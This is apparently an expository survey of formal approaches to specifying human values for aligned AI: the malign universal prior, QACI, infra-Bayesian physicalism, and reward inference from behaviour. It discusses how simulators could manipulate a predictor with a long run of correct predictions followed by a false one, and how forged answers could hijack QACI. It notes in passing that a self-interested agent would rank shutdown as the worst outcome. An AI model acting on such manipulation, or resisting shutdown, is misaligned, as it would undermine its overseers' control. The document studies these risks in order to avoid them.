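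Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) had already described how such definitions can fail. One danger is that the shortest program describes the whole universe. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so a program that lists one bit for each takes 10¹⁴ bits. By Hutter's guess, the laws of physics take about 160,000 bits, and a few hundred more would pick out the region around Ana's keyboard. If the universe is deterministic and began in a simple state, a program that simulates all of history and then reads the keyboard could be hundreds of millions of times shorter than the list. (If physics is random, the extra record of chance events could reverse the comparison.)

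This program reproduces Ana's typing perfectly, but no separate part of it is Ana. It uses the laws of physics to calculate what she read, so it can ignore the researchers' record of her reading, and it has no input for a new question. Someone could insert the question by altering the simulated screen, but the definition doesn't specify how.

Even a program of the intended kind fits the record rather than the person. If autocorrect changes Ana's spelling, the shortest program includes autocorrect. If Ben sometimes uses her computer, it also includes a partial model of Ben.

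The other main hazard Christiano describes is a being with far more computing power than Ana that simulates her and her surroundings. It could work out what the researchers' experiment will record and change her simulated environment without her noticing. If the shortest program that fits the data contains this being, the being controls what the definition returns. A different measure of complexity may fix one or another of these hazards, but apparently not all.

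### Whether the universal prior can be manipulated

The simplest account of Ana could involve somebody else. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which develops a later argument of Christiano's, compares four programs that all predict what a person will type. One simulates the person's immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, a third the whole universe, and the last a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The universal prior ignores running time, so the biggest simulation may have the shortest program. For example, the beginning of the universe is probably much simpler to describe than the present state of the Earth.

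Xu illustrates the indirect route with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Written directly, a program's 500 letters and digits would take up 5,000 characters. But the language is based on Python, so it has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as a program. Spelling out `exec` takes 40 characters, and the original program can follow in quotation marks at its normal length. The shortest version of nearly any program in this language therefore uses `exec`. Similarly, if another universe is simple enough and contains a simulation of ours, the shortest description of Ana might go through that universe.

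The inhabitants of the other universe might want to influence ours. If they found that their physics was simple, they would know that programs simulating their universe have considerable weight in the prior. They could write accurate predictions of Ana's typing in a place that a short program would be likely to read. After a long run of correct predictions, they could write a false one just when an important decision depended on it.

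Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a short rule, to estimate how simple such a universe could be. Programmers have written the rule in between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Adding a starting pattern and an instruction for reading the output brings the total to perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu argues that the data surrounding an important decision would be at least a megabyte, so the alien universe would take up only a tiny part of any program that fits the data.

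That comparison is misleading because the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference between their lengths, not their ratio. An extra 128 bits divides a program's weight by 2¹²⁸, however long the rest of it is. The aliens have to save those bits elsewhere. They can save some by imitating only people who make important decisions with a version of the prior that favours the aliens. Xu's guesses put this saving at 30 to 40 bits, a factor of between a billion and a trillion.

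The aliens may also need fewer bits to specify the observer's location. A program for our universe has to specify where Ana's keyboard is, which takes about 330 bits using coordinates. The aliens have no reason to imitate a cloud of dust, so they would already have ruled out most of those places. Either the aliens' program or the program for our universe could be shorter, depending on how many of the 330 bits this saves.

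In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he came to take the argument more seriously after being sceptical of it. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, and is probably a brain or a computer. The universal prior doesn't include this fact, so a predictor that uses it has to learn from data that its observations don't come from the inside of a star.

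Wei Dai replied to an earlier post by Wyeth with an example in which a program needs no extra length to describe alien physics, because the simulators live in a universe with our laws and a different starting state. They build a trillion physical copies of a planet like ours, with hidden machines that can change events on each one. A program that points to one copy would be about as long as a program that points to the original, so the copies together would have about a trillion times the original's weight.

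Wyeth found a limit on this, because a program for a copy also has to specify the moment when the simulators step in. There are only about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million moments can have descriptions that short. As time passes without an intervention, the remaining moments mostly need longer descriptions. But the descriptions lengthen very slowly, so the prior might keep predicting interventions for years, especially around major events.

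The best-known theorem in the prior's favour limits how badly it can predict. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it, the prior is a weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢσᵢ(x),

where each σᵢ is a rule that assigns probabilities to strings of data, and the weight wᵢ is 2 to the power of minus the description length of i. The sum covers a very broad class of rules, including every computable one. Since no term is negative, the total is at least as large as the term for the true rule. If that rule has weight 2⁻ᵏ, then the prior gives any data at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the true rule gives it. Measured in bits, its total shortfall can never exceed k.

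For k = 160,000, the theorem still permits serious harm. If the true rule gives an event probability 1 and the prior gives it 1 in 1,024, the prior loses 10 bits. The theorem would allow 16,000 such mistakes, and they could all come at critical moments. A program that makes a definite false prediction is ruled out afterwards, but the prediction may already have caused harm.

The theorem also covers only predictions of what actually happens, but a formal goal would use Ana's program to answer questions that nobody ever asks her. Wrong answers to those questions never conflict with any data, so a program loses no weight for giving them.

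Some critics argue that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile must be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly. Xu replies that nobody has to write the change into the program, because the simulated beings decide on it themselves. Others expect rival manipulators to cancel each other out. Xu answers that a hundred rivals could each act with a probability of 1 percent and so share the influence.

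The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Beings inside a computable universe could influence the universal prior, but they couldn't simulate anyone who uses it, because it is uncomputable. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs. A program that must simulate whole galaxies before producing any output is extremely slow, so the beings couldn't influence that method.

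One commenter answered that an adviser can manipulate a government without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist replied that a small approximation can completely change how a system behaves. For example, someone who ignores the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing will get the forces on the wing wrong. This objection makes the attack much less certain, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the exact prior in a definition, because the prior determines what the definition means even if nobody can calculate the prior.

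A definition could instead use a finite version of the prior, restricted to programs below a certain length and running time. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter pointed out that a similar limit on total error still holds. Another replied that the real laws of physics would take far too long to run, so the search would select some efficient program that nobody understands. The finite version might remove the simulated universes, but the selected program could still behave unlike Ana on new questions.

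Approximation also weakens the usual defence of the prior's dependence on a programming language, which is that priors based on different languages come to agree given enough data. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations to these priors don't always do so.

David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), argues that the universal prior isn't essential to Christiano's argument, which a more general argument can replace. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes "anthropic capture", a related danger for AI systems trained to make predictions. Such a system might conclude that a simulation produced its training data, and predict that the simulators will intervene. Asking it to assume something very unlikely increases the danger, because a simulation may be the best explanation of an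 unlikely event. A goal that depends on Ana's answers in a strange situation requires such an assumption.

The dispute about manipulation is still unsettled. The latest entry in GreaterWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts last edited in February 2026, is Wyeth's. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether Solomonoff's prior is universal. He builds on Putnam's argument about computable predictors. For any such predictor, one can write a program that computes the predictor's next prediction and outputs the opposite bit. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's approach faces a generalized form of this problem.

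### Finding a file

QACI picks out a person by means of a file on their computer, so it doesn't need a definition of the person. Suppose Ana opens a file q that contains a question, and later saves an answer. QACI defines what she would have answered to a different question, q′, by finding q in a model of the universe, replacing it with q′, and looking for the answer in the future of the altered world. Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, published a detailed formal version in 2023.

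Leake and Persson's formula starts with a countable set of world-states, each a complete snapshot of a possible universe. One distribution weights every possible starting state, and another weights the states that can follow any given state. They sketch both distributions using a universal quantum Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any quantum algorithm. They assume that one of those algorithms implements our physics.

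In this sketch, a state's weight is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of steps needed to reach it. After a million steps, the weight is about 10⁻¹². If the weight halved at every step, it would be about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and a universe as old as ours would get almost no weight.

The next step is to locate the file, using every pair of programs f and g where f splits a world-state into a file and everything else, and g puts a file back. Suppose the whole world is the string 011001 and Ana's file is 11, in the second and third positions. Then f returns 11 and the remainder, 0001. To replace the file with 00, we give g the new file and the same remainder, and it returns 000001. A pair qualifies only if, for every possible file of the same length, applying f to g's output returns that file and the unchanged remainder.

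A different pair could read the fourth and fifth positions and invert them. Those bits are 00, so this pair also finds the file 11, even though the bits have nothing to do with Ana. If it inserts 00, the world becomes 011111, and the file Ana opens does not change.

Such coincidences are much rarer with long files. A random place in memory matches a two-bit file one time in four, but it matches a random million-bit file with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A decoder could still produce the long file from unrelated memory if it contained the file's information, but it would then be about a million bits long.

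A location, in Leake and Persson's formula, is a function that takes any replacement file and returns the altered world. Its weight is

Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [S(ω, ω′) / (R(g) + R(f))].

The sum covers all the pairs (f, g) and world-states ω that give this location. The other symbols mean the following:

- K(f, g | ξ) is larger for simpler pairs. The extra information ξ might describe how to read a laptop's memory from the laws of physics, so that several searches can share that description and pay for it once.
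- δ(ω) is the weight of ω in the period of time under search. Only the states with the highest weight count, among those where f finds the file. This favours the nearest match over copies that an adversary might make later.
- ω′ is the world that g produces when it replaces the file with b′, and the average covers every possible b′.
- S(ω, ω′) measures how much past the two worlds have in common. It adds up the earlier states from which both could have developed, so a pair loses weight if it changes far more of the world than the file.
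- R(g) and R(f) are the running times of the two programs on the altered world, so slow programs lose weight.

Now suppose that two decoders both find the question. One needs 15 bits and reads the file that Ana will open. The other needs 10 bits and reads a backup on a second disk. If a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ and all the other factors are equal, the backup gets 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the file that matters. (Leake and Persson's own sketch of K appears to square these weights, which would raise the ratio to 1,024.)

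The other factors could reverse this. If the decoder for the backup took 64 times as long to run, the right file would be favored by two to one. But running time and simplicity depend on how the computer stores its data. They have no particular connection with which copy Ana reads.

Two large pieces of data, called observations, help restrict the search to our world. The first is produced before the question file exists, and the second after the file exists but before the AI starts. Together they have to contain enough detail to distinguish our world from others. The formula looks for the first observation, then for the question in its future, then for the second observation after the question. This would exclude many simulated or distant worlds, but it wouldn't exclude the backup, which is in the same world as the original and could be almost as old.

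### Forged answers

After inserting the new question q′, the formula searches the future for an answer. The answer isn't known in advance, so the formula can't look for a known file this time. Leake and Persson instead require the answer to begin with a signature, a long string calculated from the answer and q′ together. A random string has almost no chance of beginning with the right signature. If the formula replaced the backup, Ana would answer the original question, and her signature wouldn't match q′.

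The signature should also take a lot of computation to calculate, so that a decoder that produced one itself would get less weight because of its longer running time. Leake and Persson hope to find a more formal way to check that neither the decoders nor the AI calculates the signature.

Unlike an ordinary digital signature, this one doesn't depend on a secret key, so anyone in the altered world who knows q′ and has enough computing power can sign an answer, including an intruder on Ana's computer. A valid signature is good evidence that something has processed the question, but it isn't evidence that Ana did.

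A later step in the formula also weakens the protection. For each possible location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the results to add up to 1, so that a correct location doesn't count for less just because its answer is hard to find. But K gives every decoder some weight, including decoders that contain a forged signature. Replacing the backup could still produce signed answers, all of them forgeries, and the rescaling would give them the full weight of that location. In the example with the two disks, they would outweigh Ana's real answer by 32 to 1.

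An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, anticipated some of these problems. When applied to altered worlds, so many of its programs for extracting files might return garbage that they outweigh the few that work. The programs might also find question-and-answer exchanges in the distant future, where hostile AIs could create vast numbers of them. The post proposed favouring exchanges that causally precede the AI, which the 2023 formula is meant to do through the order of the observations and the preference for nearby states. The post also mentions hostile programs in the universal prior, which the later formula's simplicity weights don't clearly remove.

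If everything works, the answer is a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1, so it is not a utility function over outcomes. Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function over outcomes but saw no advantage in it. A theorem that compared their score with human preferences would also have to link actions to their results.

Leake and Persson believed their formula contained most of the critical details, and it appears to be the most complete published version of the method. It still has placeholders for the signature function, the measure of simplicity and the way to combine different answers. Their post defines the quantities but doesn't prove that the right file gets most of the weight. The earlier sketch expresses only the hope "that desired carvings generally outweigh undesired carvings", where a carving is a way of separating a file from the rest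 of the world.

A useful theorem would assume something about how Ana's computer stores files and show that most of the weight falls on locations that change what she reads. Researchers could also test the method on a small simulated computer, where they would know which file was right. Success there would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the method works on physics.

### Asking which computations a universe runs

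Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, starts from the idea that value belongs to computations, not to the physical things that run them. Ana would be a program, and a universe would contain her if it ran that program. It wouldn't matter whether physicists described her as atoms or quantum fields.

Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid rules that connect a physical theory to one observer's camera. For an agent that thinks in terms of its own observations, "every pixel goes black" is a very simple event. The agent therefore gives considerable weight to the hypothesis that the world changes completely when this happens, so a towel thrown over the camera would make it doubt its physics. In a description of the universe from the outside, a towel on a camera is a complicated event with no special importance.

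In an infra-Bayesian model, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent makes the choice that does best under the worst distribution in the set. In AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of a sequence in which the odd-numbered bits are unpredictable. A single distribution might give each of these bits a 50 percent chance of being 1, which is wrong if only a third are. A set of distributions can allow for both possibilities.

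A hypothesis in this theory concerns both physics and mathematics. Φ is the set of possible physical states. Γ is the set of possible tables of program outputs, so for a single program that returns 0 or 1, Γ has two members. The hypothesis Θ is a set of joint distributions over Γ and Φ.

Kosoy treats a program's output as uncertain, even though mathematics determines it, because the question "Is the universe calculating 2 + 2?" has no interesting answer for somebody who already takes the result for granted. Every universe would then count as calculating it. Instead, one has to leave the result open and then check whether the physical state depends on it.

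Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and Φ records only whether a lamp is on. If the lamp is on exactly when the program returns 1, the lamp reveals the result, so the universe runs the program. If the lamp is on half the time whatever the result, there is no evidence that the universe runs it. Now suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the result is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel proved that the largest possible probability that the program is not running is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3.

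The bridge transform extends this to any number of programs. It converts Θ into a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x), where y is a table of program outputs, x is a physical state, and α is a set of tables, including y, that are physically indistinguishable. If all the tables in α list the same output for a program, the universe runs that program.

The definition tests a distribution over triples by changing the table of outputs. For every function s that turns one table into another, if we replace each y with s(y) and discard the triples where s(y) isn't in α, what remains, ignoring α, must be one of the distributions that Θ allows. This means we can change the mathematics freely as long as it stays consistent with all the information about it that the physical world contains.

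Several theorems show how the transform behaves when the ontology changes. Replacing a description in terms of ordinary objects with a more detailed one in terms of atoms can reveal additional running programs, but it can't remove any. If the extra detail depends on the programs only through the coarser description, the result doesn't change. An AI with a goal about computations could therefore adopt a new theory of physics without inventing a new translation for its goal. These proofs cover finite sets and a finite period of time.

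Kosoy and Appel also expect some protection against manipulators. Since the theory doesn't need a separate rule to locate the camera, simulators can't gain an advantage by making that rule shorter. The attack would remain possible, but hypotheses involving simulators would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the truth. The argument is informal, and the original theory has no theorem about how quickly an agent would learn which hypothesis is right.

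The transform can also identify the wrong thing. A printed transcript of Ana's answers depends on what her program returns, just as the lamp does in the example, so a universe containing the transcript counts as running the program on those questions. An AI that cares about whether Ana's program is running might accept a sufficiently complete record of her in place of Ana.

It is also unclear whether the transform describes the universe or the agent's knowledge. If every distribution in Θ agrees on a program's output, that output counts as physically present everywhere, even if nothing calculates it. Kosoy and Appel tentatively suggest that this may still be objective, because an agent that learns the output is part of the universe and now stores that information.

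### Preferring an empty universe

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't. The program in the lamp example runs with a probability of at least 0.7, and it might run for certain in some detail of the lamp that Φ leaves out. This limitation restricts what an agent can want if it plans for the worst case.

A loss function (the opposite of a utility function) might assign 0 to an empty universe and 10 to a universe that contains only a mind in agony. The theory can't rule out that the apparently empty universe runs that mind somewhere, and it evaluates each universe by the worst case, so both get a loss of 10. Kosoy and Appel proved more generally that any loss function leads to the same evaluations as one that never increases when the universe runs more computations. They call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

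The principle implies that destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world can never make things worse, even if everyone in it is suffering. It also implies that an agent that cares only about its own experiences would rank death as the worst outcome, which would be a bad property in an AI that people may need to switch off.

Many people, including one of Chlipala's readers, would prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering. If Pref(H) includes that preference, no monotonic utility function can match Pref(H), so the theorem that U matches Pref(H) would be false for every U the theory allows.

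Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. People might not be consistent physicalists, or their preference for death over agony might reflect uncertainty about an afterlife. It might also be right to accept the principle despite its odd consequences. None of these responses would make a monotonic function agree with what people say they prefer.

Another option was to assume that the universe runs only the programs that its physical state reveals. An agent could then treat an empty universe as empty. But a more detailed description might reveal a program that the agent had excluded, so the theorems about moving to a new ontology would no longer hold under this assumption.

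Kosoy and Appel thought that the principle might do little damage in practice, because an AI whose only choices are annihilation and something worse has probably already made a terrible mistake. That may be true of an AI's behaviour, but a claim that U captures human preferences also covers the outcomes people most want to avoid. Kosoy later found ways around the principle, and a non-monotonic version of the theory now allows the loss to rise when a universe runs more computations, so an agent can rank an empty universe above a terrible one. Kosoy has also reported a way to apply the theory to quantum physics, which the original theory did not cover.

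Researchers applying the theory still have to specify which program is Ana. In the original examples, an agent cares about its own program, whose code it can read, or about something like diamonds, which a theory of physics can define. Kosoy has proposed using the theory to align an AI with its user. The proposal, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation, needs a test that identifies the user among all the programs a universe runs. If researchers instead fitted a program to a year of Ana's typing, they might get a program for the whole universe, or one that includes Ben.

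## Deriving preferences from a person's brain or behaviour

Suppose researchers have found Ana in their model of the universe and have a program that computes everything she would do. They can read every line of the program, but they still have to work out her utility function because no line is labelled as such.

### An agent with three buttons

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with a much simpler agent in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent can press button 0 or button 1, and it starts by pressing button 0 repeatedly. Each time an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to its other button. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts down. That is the agent's whole algorithm, so nobody can learn anything more about it by watching it or taking it apart.

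At least three reward functions fit this agent. A reward function scores each step, and the agent's utility is the total of those scores. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from a constraint, such as an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing, so that it always does what it wants. If the outsider presses X once, after 30 of 100 turns, the agent scores 30 under the first function, 70 under the second and 100 under the third.

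Several readers objected that the agent has no wants. One compared it to a retractable pen, which marks paper or doesn't depending on whether someone has pressed the button. That reader suggested attributing rewards only to agents that predict the consequences of their actions and pick the one with the highest score, as a chess program does. Armstrong replied that many human values resemble the agent's, because random considerations sway them and people aren't sure which ones matter. Even a chess program's goals can be ambiguous. If it goes to great lengths to protect its bishops, it may want to keep them, or a programming mistake may make it overrate them when it wants only to win.

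### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong proved theorems about this kind of ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). A person's policy, π, specifies what they do in every situation. A planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, including any mistakes the person makes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer can't help.

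Suppose Ana drinks coffee from Monday to Thursday and tea on Friday. Her colleagues think that she likes coffee and that on Fridays she is tired and presses the wrong button. At least four other explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What an AI with this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink, with a slip on Fridays | 1 for coffee, −1 for tea | Coffee every day |
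| Always picks the best drink | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | Tea on Friday, coffee on other days |
| Always picks the worst drink | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | Coffee on Friday, tea on other days |
| Ignores the reward and does what Ana does | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Picks the worst drink, with a slip on Fridays | −1 for coffee, 1 for tea | Tea every day |

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π for every reward function.

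A wrong guess can have severe consequences, which Mindermann and Armstrong measure by regret, the difference between the best result available and the one the AI achieves. They cite a theorem that whatever an AI does without knowing the true reward function, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. If an AI serves coffee to someone who scores coffee −1 and tea 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin instead gives an expected regret of 1, both for this person and for one with the opposite tastes, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

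### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and Armstrong at first expected description length to help here too. The proof that it doesn't help starts with the shortest program that specifies a planner and reward function compatible with Ana's behaviour. One short instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives Ana's policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever Ana does. So these degenerate explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

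The proof holds even if the best way to predict a person's behaviour is to describe their tastes and their mistakes. A program can use that description to calculate what the person does, then label all of it as what they wanted, including the mistakes.

The reversed pair, in which Ana hates coffee and is bad at avoiding it, is no easier to exclude, because a program for it needs only two changes of sign, one in the planner and one in the reward. Simplicity therefore isn't a reliable way to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

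Both arguments depend on the programming language, as any use of description length does. Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to give its size for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which choice in the Allais paradox was rational, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An accepted explanation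 of Ana would have to include these judgements, which her policy doesn't settle. If including them made the explanation 90 bits longer than a degenerate one, the universal prior would favour the degenerate one by a factor of 2⁹⁰.

This part of the argument isn't a proof, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if no explanation were shorter than the accepted one, the reversed one would be about as short.

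The theorems show that behaviour doesn't determine a reward function unless someone makes assumptions about the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and can't be learned from observing behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would be sufficient. Armstrong's post opens with a stronger claim than the theorems support, that humans have no values.

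### How people read one another

Ben can usually tell what Ana wants, and she usually agrees with him. When a stranger turns red, shouts and throws a punch, everyone concludes that he is angry and wants to hurt someone. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people succeed at this because they share assumptions. Evolution gave them similar ways of guessing what someone wants, which they use on themselves as well as on others. Ben's guess about Ana therefore tends to match her own account, and it also predicts what she'll do next.

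This explanation is convincing, and it implies that an AI with the same assumptions could read people too. But people can't easily write those assumptions down, and the way they read each other works best in familiar situations and varies between cultures. In one study, Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

Engineers often build such assumptions into a system without noticing. To train a clickbait detector, for example, they collect headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read, then adjust the detector until its output looks right. Both steps rely on the engineers' own judgement of what readers want.

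One critic argued that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. Someone simulating every transistor in a computer never has to mention files, and there are many ways to map electrical states onto files. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that preferences aren't real, but it is less helpful for finding preferences, because a manufacturer can supply the format in which a disk stores its files, and nobody has a similar document for brains.

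Brains contain more information than behaviour does. If researchers found that Ana's brain stores a score for each drink and then searches for the highest, they could reject the planner that ignores rewards, because it misdescribes what happens inside her. They would still be assuming that the stored scores are her preferences. A smoker's brain may give cigarettes a high score even though the smoker wishes it didn't. The agent with three buttons also remains ambiguous, even to someone who has read its entire algorithm.

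Another option is to state the normative assumptions openly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. On this assumption, Ana could be choosing tea on Fridays to save effort when she is tired. The assumption also counts against the planners that pick the worst drink, since working hard to get what one hates wastes effort. But it doesn't rule out that Ana simply likes tea on Fridays.

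A reader of Armstrong's post proposed assuming that people learn. A toddler's first choice between a cupcake and a cricket reveals little, but if the toddler reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth time, one can infer a preference. This inference is sensible for snacks, but addiction also makes a choice more frequent with repetition.

Assumptions of this kind can have practical value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that a model of people's systematic irrationality can make inferred rewards more accurate. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of its outputs.)

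### When behaviour identifies a reward

Most research on inferring rewards assumes a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Researchers in both commonly assume that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. If Ana picks coffee 73 percent of the time and tea 27 percent, the ratio is about 2.7, which is roughly e, so under this assumption coffee is worth about one unit more to her than tea.

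The value of an option includes its later consequences, and this leaves an ambiguity. Let h be any function that gives a number to each state of the world. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

predicts the same behaviour as r. Here a is an action in state s, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and β is the factor by which the person discounts the future.

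For example, suppose Ana walks from her desk through a corridor to the kitchen and back. Let h be 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting. Ana gains 5 extra points each time she enters the corridor and loses 5 each time she leaves it. These cancel on every round trip, so we can't tell from any record of her walks whether she enjoys entering the corridor and hates leaving it.

The difference matters if the world changes. Suppose builders remove the corridor, so that leaving the desk leads straight to the kitchen. The altered reward function still gives 5 extra points for leaving the desk and 5 for leaving the kitchen, but nothing cancels them any more. An AI that relied on this function would conclude that Ana wants to walk back and forth all day.

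Recent work shows how far this ambiguity extends. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, for a known world and discount factor, behaviour identifies the reward except for the choice of h. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, except that behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in situations that never arise. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy, and narrows them down by assuming the true one has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

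Rawat and Rust describe two other ways to remove the ambiguity. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers. If researchers already know the reward for one action in each state, they can solve for the other 20. But if the rewards they started with are wrong, the others will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Alternatively, researchers can observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, which identifies the reward up to a constant.

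Under such assumptions the methods can be very useful. Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences about routes from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved by 16 to 24 percent on a measure of route quality. But choosing a route is a narrow problem, and it is reasonable to assume that most drivers are trying to reach their destination.

A good fit doesn't confirm the assumed planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If people don't actually choose the way the model assumes, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be theirs. Observing people in more environments doesn't solve this, because an unknown planner may make different mistakes in each one.

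*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can't always tell from choices alone whether a person's perception is biased. Suppose Ana chooses between two coffee machines. One makes a good cup 60 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, but she mistakes half of the bad cups for good ones, so she experiences 80 percent and 60 percent good cups. Her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person whose machines really do make 80 and 60 percent good cups. If an observer sees only the choices and doesn't know how good the machines are, any test they use will misclassify at least one of the two people with a probability of one half or more.

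An observer who can interfere may do better. Suppose the observer secretly makes one machine produce only bad cups. An unbiased person eventually stops using it, but someone with a strong confirmation bias keeps using it because they discount bad news about a machine they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that after enough bad cups, a single further choice can reveal the bias with any desired accuracy, if the person initially trusted the machine enough. The test can fail for other biases. If Ana's only error were to mistake some good cups for bad ones, the test would not distinguish her from an unbiased person, because both would see only bad cups. The test also compares two specified planners, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong allow every planner, including one under which an unbiased person keeps using the machine out of loyalty.

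*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of the point about passive observation. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method based on the records fails at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the records are. The paper adds that interventions, reliable statements of preference or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can remove the problem. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't solve it by itself, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that always defeats her wishes would make her give the wrong answer. Believing her requires a normative assumption, though one most people would accept.

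### From a brain to a decision algorithm

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI includes the missing assumptions in a formal goal. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the project, which Ku wrote as computer code in setlX, a language based on set theory. The code also assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

For each brain, the code first searches for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. The algorithm must have the same causal structure as the brain and compress its behaviour well. It must also be charitable, meaning that it portrays the person as coherent and rational as far as possible.

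The code then assigns meanings to the parts of the algorithm. The simplest mental states are sensations, which refer only to their own occurrence. More complex states combine these by logic and causation, as in "the cause of this sensation". A brain state can therefore refer to coffee without anyone writing a physical definition of coffee.

Next, the code looks for higher-order preferences, which are a person's standards for what to value and how to decide. For example, Ben may crave cigarettes but wish he didn't. Ku's method simulates many ways his brain could develop and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to developments that better satisfy his own standards without unrelated changes. Finally, it merges the results for different people.

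These requirements count against most of the explanations in the table for Ana's drinks. If her brain contains states that work like preferences, an algorithm that ignores rewards has the wrong causal structure. Charity counts against an algorithm that always picks the worst drink. Charity is a normative assumption, which Ku states openly. But the code also has to balance charity against compression and causal structure, and a different balance could lead it to attribute different preferences to Ana.

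One critic asked how the method recognizes an unrelated change, since what counts as a bias for one person may be a taste for another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This rule is clear, but it works only if the method identifies those standards correctly. Another critic worried about people whose social position makes them want to keep their moral views fixed. Ku replied that the method follows only correct reasoning from a person's standards and leaves out the effects of status. That reply doesn't help if someone's deepest standards really include never reconsidering their moral views.

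Another objection concerned what counts as the best explanation. Someone with a complete physical model of Ben's brain could predict him perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires, so the critic asked for whom the decision algorithm was a better explanation. The critic thought an AI should model people by their own standards for attributing wants. Ku holds that a physical state is a desire if it plays the right role in the brain, no matter who is explaining it.

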